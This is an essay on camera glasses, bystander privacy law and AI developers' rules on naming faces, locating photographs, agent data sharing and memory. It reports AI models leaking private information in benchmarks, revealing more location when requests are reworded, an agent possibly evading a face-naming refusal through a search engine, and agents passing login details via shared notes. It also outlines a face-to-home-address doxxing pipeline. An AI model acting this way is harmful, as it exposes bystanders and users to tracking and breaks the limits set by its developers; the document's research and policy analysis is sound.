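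The best-known camera glasses are the Ray-Ban Meta, which connect to an app on the wearer's phone. A touch or a spoken command starts a photo or video. Doughty Street Chambers' *Through the looking glass*, a London barrister's guide to English law on the glasses, uses Meta's privacy notice to describe how recordings are handled. A recording may stay on the glasses until it is uploaded to the app. Meta may collect it if the wearer has turned on cloud processing, asks the assistant about what is in view, or uploads it to a Meta service. Livestreams go through Facebook or Instagram. The voice assistant sometimes activates by mistake and may pick up other people talking, and in some circumstances trained reviewers or outside contractors handle the material.

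Wearers of camera glasses may not realise that other people may watch their recordings. According to CNIL, a class action in California accuses Meta of failing to disclose that contractors reviewed videos from its glasses. The videos reportedly showed nudity, sex and people using the bathroom.

A small light on the frame comes on when the glasses take a picture or record video. A bystander who notices the light and knows what it means can tell that the camera is working, but not whether the wearer is livestreaming, has asked an AI system about her, or has sent the picture somewhere a contractor might see it. Meta tells wearers not to cover the light, but Horne (2026) mentions in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that some people physically disable it to film secretly. CNIL says some regulators doubt the lights work even when intact, because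 nobody has tested them thoroughly in the field.

### From a face to a home address

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that a wearer could identify strangers by combining camera glasses with available online services. They streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Instagram, where a computer program picked out faces and submitted them to PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public. A language model extracted a likely name and other details from the matching pages. People-search sites then supplied information such as a home address or phone number, and the results appeared on the wearer's phone. In their video, the students greeted strangers on the subway as if they knew them. They did not release the code, and they published instructions for leaving the databases they used.

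A video shows the successes its makers chose, so it is poor evidence of how often the method names the right person. It does show that the method can be built from existing parts. Meta correctly pointed out that the same software would work with a picture from any camera. But people tend to notice a stranger pointing a phone at their face, while someone wearing camera glasses only has to look at them.

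Meta has also worked on face recognition of its own. On 13 February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the company planned to add it to the glasses, possibly within the year. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, immediately asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to stop the plan. It argued that the glasses already let wearers record people covertly, with no warning except a light that is easy to circumvent.

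In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that the Meta AI app contained code for a feature called NameTag. If Meta had switched it on, it would have alerted wearers when it recognised somebody in view. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code had been there since January, turned faces into faceprints and stored unrecognised ones on the phone. *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (Campbell, 2026) adds that a researcher who reviewed the code found that it sent nothing to Meta's servers.

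A day after the WIRED report, Meta removed the facial recognition code from an app installed on more than 50 million phones, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). A spokesman called the feature purely exploratory, and the company denied that the timing of the removal was related to the report. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit public pressure for the removal in *VICTORY*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

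Keeping faceprints on the phone would protect bystanders from a central database like Clearview's, but it could weaken bystanders' legal position. Regulators in Canada and Australia held companies responsible even for faceprints that existed for milliseconds. But if only the wearer's phone holds the faceprints, the person responsible may be the wearer, whom privacy law often exempts. Limiting the feature to the wearer's friends would not avoid the problem, because the software has to compute a stranger's faceprint to find out that she is not a friend.

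American legislators have mostly sent letters asking questions, which put pressure on a company but do not bind it. In March 2026 Edward Markey and two other senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company would get express consent from everyone whose face the glasses captured, including bystanders (Senator Markey's office, 2026). It is hard to see how it could do so in a crowded station. In October Markey and Ron Wyden opened an inquiry into claims that the glasses capture sensitive images without consent and that Meta trains AI models on them (Law360, *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) quotes their description of the product as "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". The senators asked for a reply by 25 November.

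### A camera in a pen

The closest judicial precedent involves a camera hidden in a pen. Ryan Jarvis, an English teacher at a Canadian high school, used one to film female students in classrooms, hallways and other common areas without their knowledge. Most of the videos focused on their faces, upper bodies and breasts. A school board policy prohibited such filming. Prosecutors charged Jarvis with a form of voyeurism that consists of secretly watching or recording, for a sexual purpose, someone in "circumstances that give rise to a reasonable expectation of privacy".

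Jarvis argued that the students had no such expectation because they knew that other people could see them. Two courts acquitted him, the second because it accepted that argument. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Jarvis* (2019) unanimously reversed the acquittal. Chief Justice Wagner, writing for six of the nine judges, asked whether someone in the students' position could reasonably expect to be spared the particular kind of watching or filming that took place. His list of considerations for answering that question is not exhaustive:

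1. the place;
2. whether the person was watching or recording;
3. whether the subject knew or consented;
4. how it was done, including for how long and with what technology;
5. what it captured, including whether it targeted someone or focused on intimate parts of the body;
6. any rules or policies that applied;
7. the relationship between the two people, especially one of trust or authority;
8. the purpose;
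9. the subject's personal attributes, such as being a child.

This test avoids the difficulty that *Katz* left for people in public. The American aerial cases asked whether a person had exposed something to view, and a woman crossing a station has exposed her face. Wagner asked what kind of attention she had reason to expect. Someone lying on a blanket in a park expects other visitors to see her and may expect to appear in the background of their photographs, but she does not expect anyone to point a telephoto lens up her skirt. Wagner thought secretly filming a woman breastfeeding in a quiet corner of a coffee shop would raise similar concerns. By the same reasoning, the woman in the green coat might have to accept appearing in the background of the café picture but not having someone search for her name, though the judges ruled only on recording.

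The test also still applies as recording devices become more common. The Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary explains that people need not accept violations of privacy just because technology has made them easier. The fact that camera pens were on sale did not weaken the students' claim to privacy.

Three judges agreed with the result but objected to borrowing, as Wagner had, from cases about police searches. They reasoned that those cases concern the state's power over a citizen, which is absent when one private person films another. Their objection is a good reason to be wary of copying police law into rules for glasses, but it weakens the list itself less, because most of the list makes sense without any knowledge of search law.

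### A school, a gym, a train and a street

In a school, nearly every consideration favours the person being filmed. McLennan Ross (2019), a Canadian law firm, notes that the judges in Jarvis's case did not treat a school as an entirely public place and distinguished its security cameras from a hidden camera at close range. A teacher who filmed pupils through glasses would be in much the same position as Jarvis. A pupil wearing the glasses would have no authority over the people filmed, but their age and any school policy would still matter.

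A gym is harder to judge. Members know that others can see them, and many people film their own exercises, so someone on the next machine may expect to appear at the edge of a video, but not to have a stranger film her body through a whole set. These videos differ in their target and duration, but only the wearer can easily tell which kind the glasses are taking. Many gyms also have rules on filming, which would be relevant.

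On a train, the main consideration is how long the filming lasts. A tourist who films the view catches other passengers for a few seconds, while someone wearing camera glasses in the opposite seat can film one passenger for forty minutes without raising a hand. That passenger may have nowhere else to sit. Wagner mentioned public transport when he described people using phones to take pictures up women's skirts, so being in an open carriage does not defeat a claim to privacy.

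The claim is weakest in the street, where people appear in strangers' pictures all the time, but it becomes stronger when the wearer picks someone out. Doughty Street Chambers describes reports of men who approach women while secretly filming them and post the videos online. One woman, whom the BBC called Alice, was filmed this way in a London shopping centre. When she asked for the video to be removed, she was told that this was a "paid service", and the police had too little information to take the case further. English judges have used a list much like Wagner's for photographs taken in the street. In *Murray v Big Pictures* (2008), about a picture of J. K. Rowling's young child, they considered the child's age, the activity, the place, the purpose and the lack of consent.

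Wagner did not weight the factors in his list, so two judges could apply it to the same gym video and disagree. The list is also part of the test for a criminal offence, and the form of that offence used against Jarvis covers only secret filming for a sexual purpose. That form may not cover a man who films women to earn money from the videos, or someone who films openly, although Wagner accepted that open filming can also breach a reasonable expectation of privacy. The list is more useful as a guide to what a wearer, a venue or an AI system should notice than as a rule.

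### Where wearers and bystanders disagree

In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in mainland China about camera glasses. They asked 232 current or potential wearers how reasonable it would be to record in six situations and how willing they would be to protect others. They asked the other 293 to imagine the same situations as bystanders. Most answers were on a seven-point scale.

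Wearers rated recording above the neutral midpoint in every situation, from 5.9 for a travel video in the street to 4.2 for filming a workout in a gym. Bystanders were more worried overall, but the difference varied by setting.

| Situation | Kind of place, as the researchers classed it | How much more concerned bystanders were |
|---|---|---|
| Street, with travel companions | Public | 0.51 points |
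| Mall, among strangers | Public | 0.72 points |
| Meeting room, with colleagues | Semi-public | No significant difference |
| Hospital, among strangers | Semi-public | No significant difference |
| Party, with friends | Private or sensitive | 0.79 points |
| Gym, among strangers | Private or sensitive | 0.42 points |

Bystanders were most concerned in the gym and the hospital, but their concern differed most from wearers' at the party and in the mall. This may be because wearers also recognise a hospital as sensitive but underestimate how much people mind at a party or in a shop.

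Wearers recognised the problem but were less willing to address it than bystanders wanted. In the gym, bystanders' wish for control over the sharing of footage exceeded wearers' willingness to give it by about one point, and the gaps were smaller for asking for consent and giving notice. The pattern was similar in the hospital. Across all six situations, the two groups differed significantly on only two of the ten forms of information and protection, namely control over sharing and consent beforehand. Both let a bystander refuse, whereas most of the others only tell her what is happening or limit the harm afterwards.

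Only about 41 percent of bystanders and 35 percent of wearers thought the recording light was sufficient. Many called it too small, hard to see in bright surroundings, easy to cover or meaningless to anyone who did not know the device. Bystanders most wanted a sound alert, while wearers were slightly more likely to favour simply telling people. Between 65 and 90 percent of bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would react in some way, most often by avoiding the camera. In the mall, 80 percent said they would avoid it.

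These figures describe intentions in imagined scenes. People who say they would avoid a camera may not notice one, or may do nothing if they do. The sample was well educated, and under a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses. Wearers with more experience were less concerned about bystanders, while bystanders' concern stayed high regardless of how familiar they were with the devices. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gaps are structural, which seems too strong for average differences of about half a point. The evidence that people object to different things in different places is firmer.

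In a second study, the researchers interviewed ten pairs of people, each made up of a specialist in human–computer interaction and an experienced wearer. The pairs rated twelve ways of protecting bystanders. Geofencing, which automatically switches recording off in places such as changing rooms, scored highest for privacy, with 6.8 out of 7 from the specialists and 6.0 from the wearers. The two groups disagreed about a ring of lights around the lens. Wearers rated it 5.7 for privacy, while specialists rated it only 3.9, and one specialist said that two millimetres of tape would defeat it.

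Asking permission scored well on privacy and badly on convenience. A wearer pointed out that a system that sends a request to each bystander's phone might mean negotiating with a hundred people at a tourist site. Another participant objected to making bystanders signal with their hands, because it moved the work of protecting privacy from the person recording to the person recorded. Most participants settled on visible lights for public places. They were more open to spoken announcements and requests for permission in offices and similar places, and preferred automatic shutdown in sensitive ones. Twenty people, half of them specialists in their twenties, cannot show what the public would accept, but their reasons for rejecting each method apply well beyond China.

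### Advice to wearers and the personal-use exemption

Several texts in the G7 compendium are older than the current glasses, including one by European regulators from 2014 and one by an international working group from 2015. Most of the compendium's recommendations are non-binding guidance. Canada's regulator suggests that people choose devices with a physical cover for the camera. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wants manufacturers to find better ways of informing bystanders. CNIL advises wearers to tell people nearby when the device is active, to avoid places where nobody expects a recording, and to get explicit consent before publishing someone's image.

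The household exemption limits what data protection law can require of a wearer until he posts the video publicly, though filming alone may sometimes end the exemption sooner. In the *Ryneš* case, the EU's highest court held that a man whose home camera also covered the public footpath and the house opposite could not rely on the exemption. Doughty Street Chambers points out that this reasoning extends to a camera worn in the street, but still thinks the law will often not apply to a family video kept private. These positions are hard to reconcile, and wearers cannot be expected to work out the answer for themselves.

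Japanese courts treat fixed and mobile cameras differently. They tend to dismiss complaints about surveillance cameras that were not installed to follow a particular person. The compendium suggests that camera glasses combined with face recognition and location data could lead to damages or an injunction, because they let the wearer track someone on the move.

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, said in August 2026 that the country's Privacy Act generally lets people film others for personal purposes, unless they collect, use or share the information in a way that is "highly offensive". That depends on how they filmed, how sensitive the information is and how vulnerable the person was, and disabling the warning light can make it more offensive. Webster suggests asking whether an onlooker would find the recording creepy. He also tells wearers to say that they are recording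 rather than rely on the light. He said that face recognition in glasses, which he described as a future development, would increase his concerns, and he agreed that the legal framework should be looked at.

| Rule or proposal | Where the line falls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | Publication or work use, and perhaps filming public space | In force |
| CNIL's advice to wearers | Places where recording is unexpected, and publication without consent | Recommendation |
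| New Zealand's Privacy Act | "Highly offensive" collection, use or sharing | In force, with calls for review |
| Courts in England and Wales | The entrance to the building | Confiscation announced in August 2026 |
| A light that stops recording if covered | The condition of the device | Proposed by Doughty Street Chambers |

New Zealand's limit is closer to *Jarvis* than the European exemption is, because it depends on how the wearer behaved as well as where the footage went. Its weakness is that the wearer's own sense of what is creepy may be the problem. Webster acknowledged that people who object can ask the wearer to stop, but that the recording will probably not be illegal.

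### What wearers stand to lose

Strict rules would also affect people with good reasons to wear the glasses. Surgeons can consult information without using their hands, and maintenance workers can follow instructions while repairing a machine. Glasses can warn people who have lost peripheral vision about hazards. The British regulator's testing programme has accepted an app that reminds people of tasks and helps them remember where things are at home. Webster asked New Zealanders not to call every wearer creepy, giving the example of glasses that describe the surroundings to a blind person.

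Senator Markey's office accepted, in announcing the March letter, that face recognition may offer real benefits to people who are blind or have low vision. A tool that helps a blind person recognise a colleague across a room gives them an ability that sighted people already have, whereas a tool that names strangers gives its wearer a power that nobody had before. This distinction resembles Kerr's argument about restoring an earlier balance. It would support recognising people who have agreed to be recognised by the wearer's glasses, with the software immediately deleting every other faceprint. How an AI assistant should describe strangers is a separate matter for its developer's behaviour policy.

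Filming in public also protects people from those in power. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), a federal appeals court in Boston upheld a man's right to openly film police officers making an arrest in a park. The same court later protected secret recordings of police working in public, which suggests that a rule against all covert filming would go too far. English law gives people no general right over their own image, and Doughty Street Chambers asks that any faster procedure for removing videos leave room for journalism and evidence of wrongdoing. The woman at the pharmacy and an officer making an arrest may both dislike being filmed, but the officer is exercising public power.

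### Rules at the door

Venues have been quicker than legislators to restrict camera glasses. In August 2026 the court service of England and Wales announced that it would confiscate Meta glasses from anyone entering its buildings. Earlier that year, a judge had rejected a witness's evidence after finding that someone had coached him through smart glasses while he testified. Courts in Philadelphia have also banned the glasses, and some exam rooms restrict them. Ars Technica reports bans in schools, restaurants and entertainment venues, and at DEF CON, a hackers' conference that allowed no exceptions. In 2014, after Google launched its Glass headset, American cinema owners and film studios agreed that people must switch off wearable recording devices and put them away when the film starts.

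A rule at the door has practical advantages over a general law. It applies before anyone records, and the person who enforces it is present. The victim does not have to find out who runs a pseudonymous account, as Alice would have had to. The rule can also follow the purpose of the place, which a wearer cannot learn in advance from Wagner's list or New Zealand's limit. The preference in the Chinese study for automatic shutdown in changing rooms is consistent with this, since people there cared about the place regardless of who was filming.

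Venues make rules for their own reasons. The English courts acted to protect evidence and the cinemas to protect films, and neither rule was mainly meant to protect the people nearby. A restaurant may ban camera glasses because its customers complain, while a nightclub may welcome the publicity. A mall that forbids visitors' cameras may run face recognition on its own cameras. No one controls entry to a street, and a ticket inspector cannot examine every pair of glasses on a train. Because camera glasses look ordinary, a ban mostly affects people who admit to wearing them.

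Venue rules work best where entry is controlled and most people would object to any recording, as in a courtroom, a clinic or a changing room. General law is still needed for targeted filming in the street and for what happens to a video after the wearer leaves. Geofencing, which disables cameras by location, could enforce venue rules on people who ignore them, but whoever chooses the locations could also switch off cameras around a protest where police are making arrests.

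A ban on wearing the glasses is also broader than a ban on recording. DEF CON reminded people with prescription lenses to pack another pair, which is easy if they own one. A cover that visibly blocks the camera would let them keep their glasses on. It would not help a blind visitor who relies on the camera to find the reception desk, so the venue would need to make an exception for that use and tell staff about it.

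## Rules written for AI assistants

A sign at the door restricts people who bring in cameras, but not the software that later interprets their pictures. If a man uploads a photograph that a stranger took of a café and asks an AI assistant about the woman in the green coat, data protection law may not apply to him, so what he learns depends mainly on the developer's rules for the assistant.

Developers write two kinds of rules. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product, and the developer enforces it by blocking requests or closing accounts. A behaviour policy sets out how the model should act, and the developer trains the model to follow it. OpenAI calls its behaviour policy the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own, for the model Claude, a constitution. Google's main published rules are in a usage policy, the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. Training does not guarantee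 that a model will comply. OpenAI (2025) says in the October 2025 edition of the Spec that the models it has released "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### The decision not to name faces

In 2023 OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, to Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. That July the *New York Times* reported on Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand who had used the app to learn what people in photographs looked like. The app then stopped describing faces, with a message giving privacy as the reason.

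The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, published by OpenAI in September 2023, describes how the company tested whether the model could name celebrities, members of Congress and private individuals from their pictures, then trained it to refuse. By OpenAI's own measurements, the model refused more than 98 percent of such requests and never named anyone correctly. The company cited privacy law and the risk of biased answers as reasons for caution about faces.

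By then, about 16,000 blind and low-vision people were testing Be My Eyes, and many objected. They wanted to know what the people they met looked like, which sighted people can see for themselves. OpenAI accepted part of the argument. It said it was working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone, and that it hoped one day to let blind people identify others as sighted people do.

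The objection is very strong for descriptions. A sighted person looking at the café photograph sees the woman's coat, her rough age and whether she is smiling, and there is little reason to withhold this from a blind person. The objection is also strong for naming people the user already knows, but it is not strong for naming strangers, as with camera glasses.

Famous people are a harder case. Most sighted people recognise their prime minister in a news photograph, and a model that won't name the person withholds that information from a blind reader without protecting much privacy. But a model that names only famous people will sometimes misidentify strangers who look like them.

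In 2024, Anthropic published a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) with a flat rule that Claude should respond as if it were "completely face blind". If the user said who was in a picture, Claude could discuss that person but not confirm that the face matched. This prevents users from testing guesses. Otherwise, the man with the café photograph could have named several women he knew until Claude confirmed one.

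AI assistants have since begun refusing to identify people by voice as well as by face. According to ConductAtlas, which keeps records of AI companies' policies, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 98 percent of cases, up from 83 percent in an early version.

A refusal also protects people less than it did in 2023, because assistants can now browse the web. An agent that refuses to identify a face could still upload the photo to a public face search engine and report the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI added a rule that its models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

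### Comparing the published rules

In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Clearview AI's defence of its face database, that the photos were already public online, would not satisfy this rule. The rule has root authority, the highest level, so neither the companies that build on OpenAI's models nor their users can switch it off.

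Whether information is private depends partly on context, which in OpenAI's examples is often a person's role. An assistant should give a Toronto resident the mayor's office telephone number but not the mayor's personal number. It should list estate agents in a Texas town, because they want customers to find them. If a user who wants to propose a partnership asks for the home addresses and social security numbers of everyone at a company, the assistant should refuse, even if the details have leaked online, and suggest a better way to make the proposal.

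OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the people an action affects and following relevant social and professional norms. That could cover a bystander, who is neither the user nor the customer. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, which include a ban on mass surveillance, did not change, but OpenAI now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information when it explains what root rules are for.

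Anthropic relies more on judgement. The encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* describes Anthropic's first constitution, from May 2023, as a list of principles taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The much longer constitution of January 2026 lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh against each other. The constitution also forbids Claude to help a business collect its users' data illegally, but this protects users and not the people in their pictures. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has probably widened.

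The usage policies set more specific limits. The table compares the 2025 policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, read together with their behaviour policies, and Google's December 2024 policy.

| Act | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming someone from a face | No face databases without consent, and no live biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement | No face recognition to track people without consent; Claude refuses to name people in images | No use of biometrics without the consent the law requires |
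| Describing someone | Allowed, but no inferring sensitive attributes | Allowed, but no inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data | No specific rule |
| Locating a photograph | No specific rule | No specific rule, but no tracking of a person's location without consent | No specific rule, but no tracking without consent |
| Compiling a profile | No aggregating or profiling of private information without authorisation | No collecting of private information without permission, and no scoring of social behaviour without notice or consent | No violating of privacy rights |
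| Monitoring someone | No monitoring of private information without authorisation | No tracking of location, emotions or communications without consent | No tracking or monitoring without consent |

All three companies rely mainly on consent, which an assistant can almost never check. The man who uploaded the photograph can claim that the woman agreed, and she is not there to confirm it. A consent requirement works better in a contract with a business, which has to keep records and can lose its account.

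Two of OpenAI's clauses depend on place. One forbids live identification in public spaces but, like the European ban, covers only law enforcement. A mall owner who scanned shoppers would have to fall under the clause on databases instead. The other forbids inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

Under its policy, Google may make an exception for a forbidden use if the purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic, or if a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. Google does not explain how a model would recognise such a case, which suggests that staff decide when they review an account.

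### Two gaps in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI makes an exception for material the user supplies. In one example in the 2025 Spec, the model should comply when a user uploads a school's alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from a reformatted version, and that many ordinary programs could produce it. It also tells its models to assume the user had the right to share the file.

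This reasoning suits the directory but not tracking. Someone looking for the woman in forty photographs of a street already has all the photographs but not the link between them, and the harm comes entirely from making that link. OpenAI forbids adding disallowed content that was not in the user's material, and the link could count as an addition. But the exception expressly covers classification, which includes sorting photographs by who is in them.

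Another gap appears when two root rules conflict. OpenAI tells its models to try to prevent imminent harm and to protect privacy, and to default to inaction when root rules clash. Suppose a family uploads pictures from the station and asks which exit their mother, who has dementia, took an hour ago. If the model treats her movements as private, it should do nothing. It could instead decide that a missing woman's movements are not private from a family trying to find her, but a former partner could tell the same story. The best answer is probably to urge the user to call the police at once, because officers can check who is asking and get the station's own recordings, which cover more than the family's pictures.

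An assistant most resembles a guard when it is watching video. OpenAI tells its models to interrupt a live video only if they see imminent danger to the user, such as unstable scaffolding overhead. In another example, a user is frightened by someone loitering outside the house at night. The assistant should explain how to call for help, but it would be overstepping if it called the police itself. Both examples concern what an assistant should do for the user. The 2025 Spec's privacy rule mentions neither faces nor photographs, so it offers little guidance on strangers who appear on camera.

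### Finding where a photograph was taken

Working out where a photograph was taken is the act with the fewest specific rules, and models have become good at it. A model can compare the language on a sign, road markings, plants and house styles with what it has learned from millions of other images. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could also enlarge parts of a picture and search the web for what it found. Users soon began posting photographs of restaurants and streets for it to locate. When reporters asked about the risk, OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for private information and not to identify private individuals in images, but neither safeguard clearly covers a picture of a street.

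Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested o3 on 50 photographs of the kind people post online. It placed 60 percent of them within a mile of where they were taken, and street layouts and front gardens were among the most useful clues. Fifty photographs give only a rough estimate of accuracy, but stronger models have appeared since. Covering the important clues made the model much less accurate, which helps people who know what to hide before posting.

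A model can also vary how precisely it answers. Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V where a photograph was taken. They labelled each answer by how much it revealed, from the country down to exact coordinates, and tested whether software could detect when a conversation had gone past a chosen level. General-purpose models did this well for countries and cities, but seemed to need special training to detect when an answer named a restaurant or building, the level of detail that gives a person away.

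In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model should reveal about where a photograph was taken. They had 14 leading models decide how precisely to locate real photographs and compared the answers with human judgements. The models often revealed more than people thought appropriate in sensitive settings, and rewording the request could make them reveal even more. The researchers also argue against a complete ban on locating photographs, because it would stop legitimate uses, such as helping a traveller find a viewpoint.

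Whether an assistant says where a photograph was taken should depend on whether the answer would tell the user where a particular person lives or regularly goes. Refusing only when a person is visible would miss a common danger, because a picture taken from a bedroom window may show nobody and still reveal where the photographer lives. Locating a photograph of a crowd outside a cathedral reveals only where the cathedral is. A photograph of a woman in a café falls somewhere in between. Naming the café would help a user who wants to eat there, but it would also tell the woman's former partner one place she has been.

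### Agents that share too much

An assistant that reads email and sends messages handles information its user got from other people. OpenAI tells its models to consider how sensitive data are, whether the recipient is trustworthy, what side effects the action has, and whether sharing is within what the user agreed to before passing sensitive data to another program or person. In its example, a user wants customer feedback sent to an outside research service and a summary posted on a public blog. The model should remove identifying details, check how the service handles data and show the user a draft.

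Early tests found a large gap between knowing such rules and following them. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested models in four stages. The first asked how sensitive different kinds of information were. In the last, the model had to summarize a meeting for all the participants, only some of whom knew a secret. In 39 percent of cases, GPT-4 revealed private information where people would not have, and ChatGPT did so in 57 percent.

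*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents leak sensitive information while carrying out tasks. Each of its 493 cases began as a flow of information that breaks a norm, described in the terms of contextual integrity. The researchers expanded each flow into a short story, and then into a simulated task in which the agent had read messages or files and had to write something to somebody. The models mostly answered correctly when asked directly whether a flow was acceptable. During the task, however, GPT-4 leaked the sensitive information in about 26 percent of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39 percent, although they were instructed to protect privacy.

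These cases were chosen because the right answer was to keep quiet, so they do not show how often agents leak information in ordinary use. The models are also old. The gap between what a model says it would do and what it does may still matter, because a developer who checks a model by asking what it would do will overestimate how well it protects information.

### When an assistant remembers

Mall cameras and phone companies collect data on people who did not choose to share it, whereas an AI assistant's memory mostly holds what its user willingly told it. The danger is that the assistant may bring information from one part of the user's life into another, even when no outsider is involved.

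Suppose the woman in the green coat uses an assistant herself. On Sunday she asks whether her new medicine is safe with her hay fever tablets, and mentions that she goes to the hospital every Tuesday. The assistant saves this. On Wednesday she asks it to write to her manager to decline a weekly Tuesday meeting. The memory system searches for saved facts that resemble the request and retrieves the hospital visits because they are also on Tuesdays. A draft that gave her hospital appointments as the reason would be true, relevant and polite, but it would also tell her employer that she is ill.

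The error occurs in the search, because a typical memory system represents each saved fact as a list of numbers and retrieves those closest in meaning to the new request, regardless of who may know them. The most relevant fact is often the most private one. *Beyond Disclosure* recommends that memory systems keep and enforce the limits of the original setting instead of retrieving by relevance alone. The assistant could store the hospital visits with a label marking them as health information for the woman only. When writing the email, it would then find that she is busy on Tuesdays but not the reason.

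OpenAI added rules on memory to its Model Spec in October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the change, quotes the phrase "contextual integrity" from the new text. Information that suits a private answer may be out of place in an email or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the assistant that she is pregnant, and the assistant must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Under the rules, models should not use information just because it is available. They should also distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and explain truthfully how they used stored context if the user asks.

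Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems open to this criticism, because hardly anyone would defend the leak. In a harder version of the email, the manager's assistant would ask the woman's assistant for her free times over the next three months. Her assistant could reply without mentioning the hospital, but a list with every Tuesday morning missing would suggest regular treatment to anyone who looked closely. Hiding the pattern would mean blocking out other mornings too, which would mislead a colleague.

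*Beyond Disclosure* describes a cancer survivor whom national law entitles not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor talks to a chatbot about the fear that the cancer will return, and later the same chatbot helps with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has never had access to the chatbot, reads the form and rates the applicant as a higher risk. The paper calls such harm compositional because each step is legal and necessary for the result, and together the steps carry the information out of the setting where the person shared it. Someone who checked only the chatbot or only the insurer would find nothing wrong.

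The survivor could at least read the form before sending it, but the woman cannot review what someone else tells their own assistant. If her sister asks an assistant how to support a relative with this illness, the sister's account now holds the diagnosis, and the woman can neither see nor delete it. KIberblick advises teams at work to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory. That is reasonable in an office but hard in a family, where people mostly ask for advice about each other.

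Agents can also create unplanned shared memories. During OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026, agents left notes in an outside storage service, and agents working on other tasks found them. *Beyond Disclosure* reports that agents passed on exposed login details this way. A label on a fact helps only if it stays attached when the fact is copied, and notes in shared folders have usually lost their labels.

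*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is the best quantitative test of memory. The researchers invented users with more than a hundred personal facts each and gave models tasks for which some facts were necessary and others inappropriate. The worst models revealed up to 69 percent of the facts they should have withheld. OpenAI's GPT-5 revealed 0.1 percent after one task, 9.6 percent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 percent when the researchers ran each prompt five times.

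If every task carried the same independent risk of 0.1 percent, the share revealed after 40 tasks would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4 percent. The measured figure is more than twice that, so some tasks were probably much riskier than the first. Telling models to be careful did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. A developer who measured one task at a time would have approved GPT-5, just as a court that judges each sighting of a person separately finds no search.

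### Contextual integrity as a drafting rule

OpenAI's instructions to its models now name Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, so it matters whether the theory gives usable instructions. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) argue in *What's Privacy Good for?* that it has a fundamental weakness. The theory uses norms to define which flows of information are appropriate, so a practice that has become normal cannot count as a violation. If everyone posts photographs online, posting them counts as appropriate even after new software can turn the pictures into fake pornography. They quote the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who calls the theory inherently conservative, and note that minorities may get little protection from norms set by majorities.

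This is a serious problem for AI systems, because assistants help to make practices normal. If ten million people wore glasses that named passers-by, then after a few years nobody in the station could say that being named there violated the usual norms, and the theory would no longer protect the woman.

Nissenbaum treats existing norms as a starting point rather than the final standard, so a common practice can still fail her theory's tests of how it affects people's interests, whether it is fair, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Naming people in a pharmacy queue would be wrong even if everyone did it, because it would keep some customers away.

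This answer is convincing for places such as a pharmacy, clinic, school or church, which people visit for fairly definite reasons. It is much less convincing for a street or a mall corridor, where the theory adds little to an ordinary argument about harm.

Gajavalli and colleagues propose starting instead from the harm that using personal data could do, whether or not the data are private. They surveyed 400 students about AI systems that predict who will drop out of a course or perform well in a job. Respondents expected stereotyping and discrimination when such systems used demographic data or personality traits, although they were much less inclined to see those data as inherently private. The survey covered education and hiring, not strangers in public. But the approach applies directly to the man with the café photograph, where it means considering what he could do with the woman's name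 and address without first deciding what is customary.

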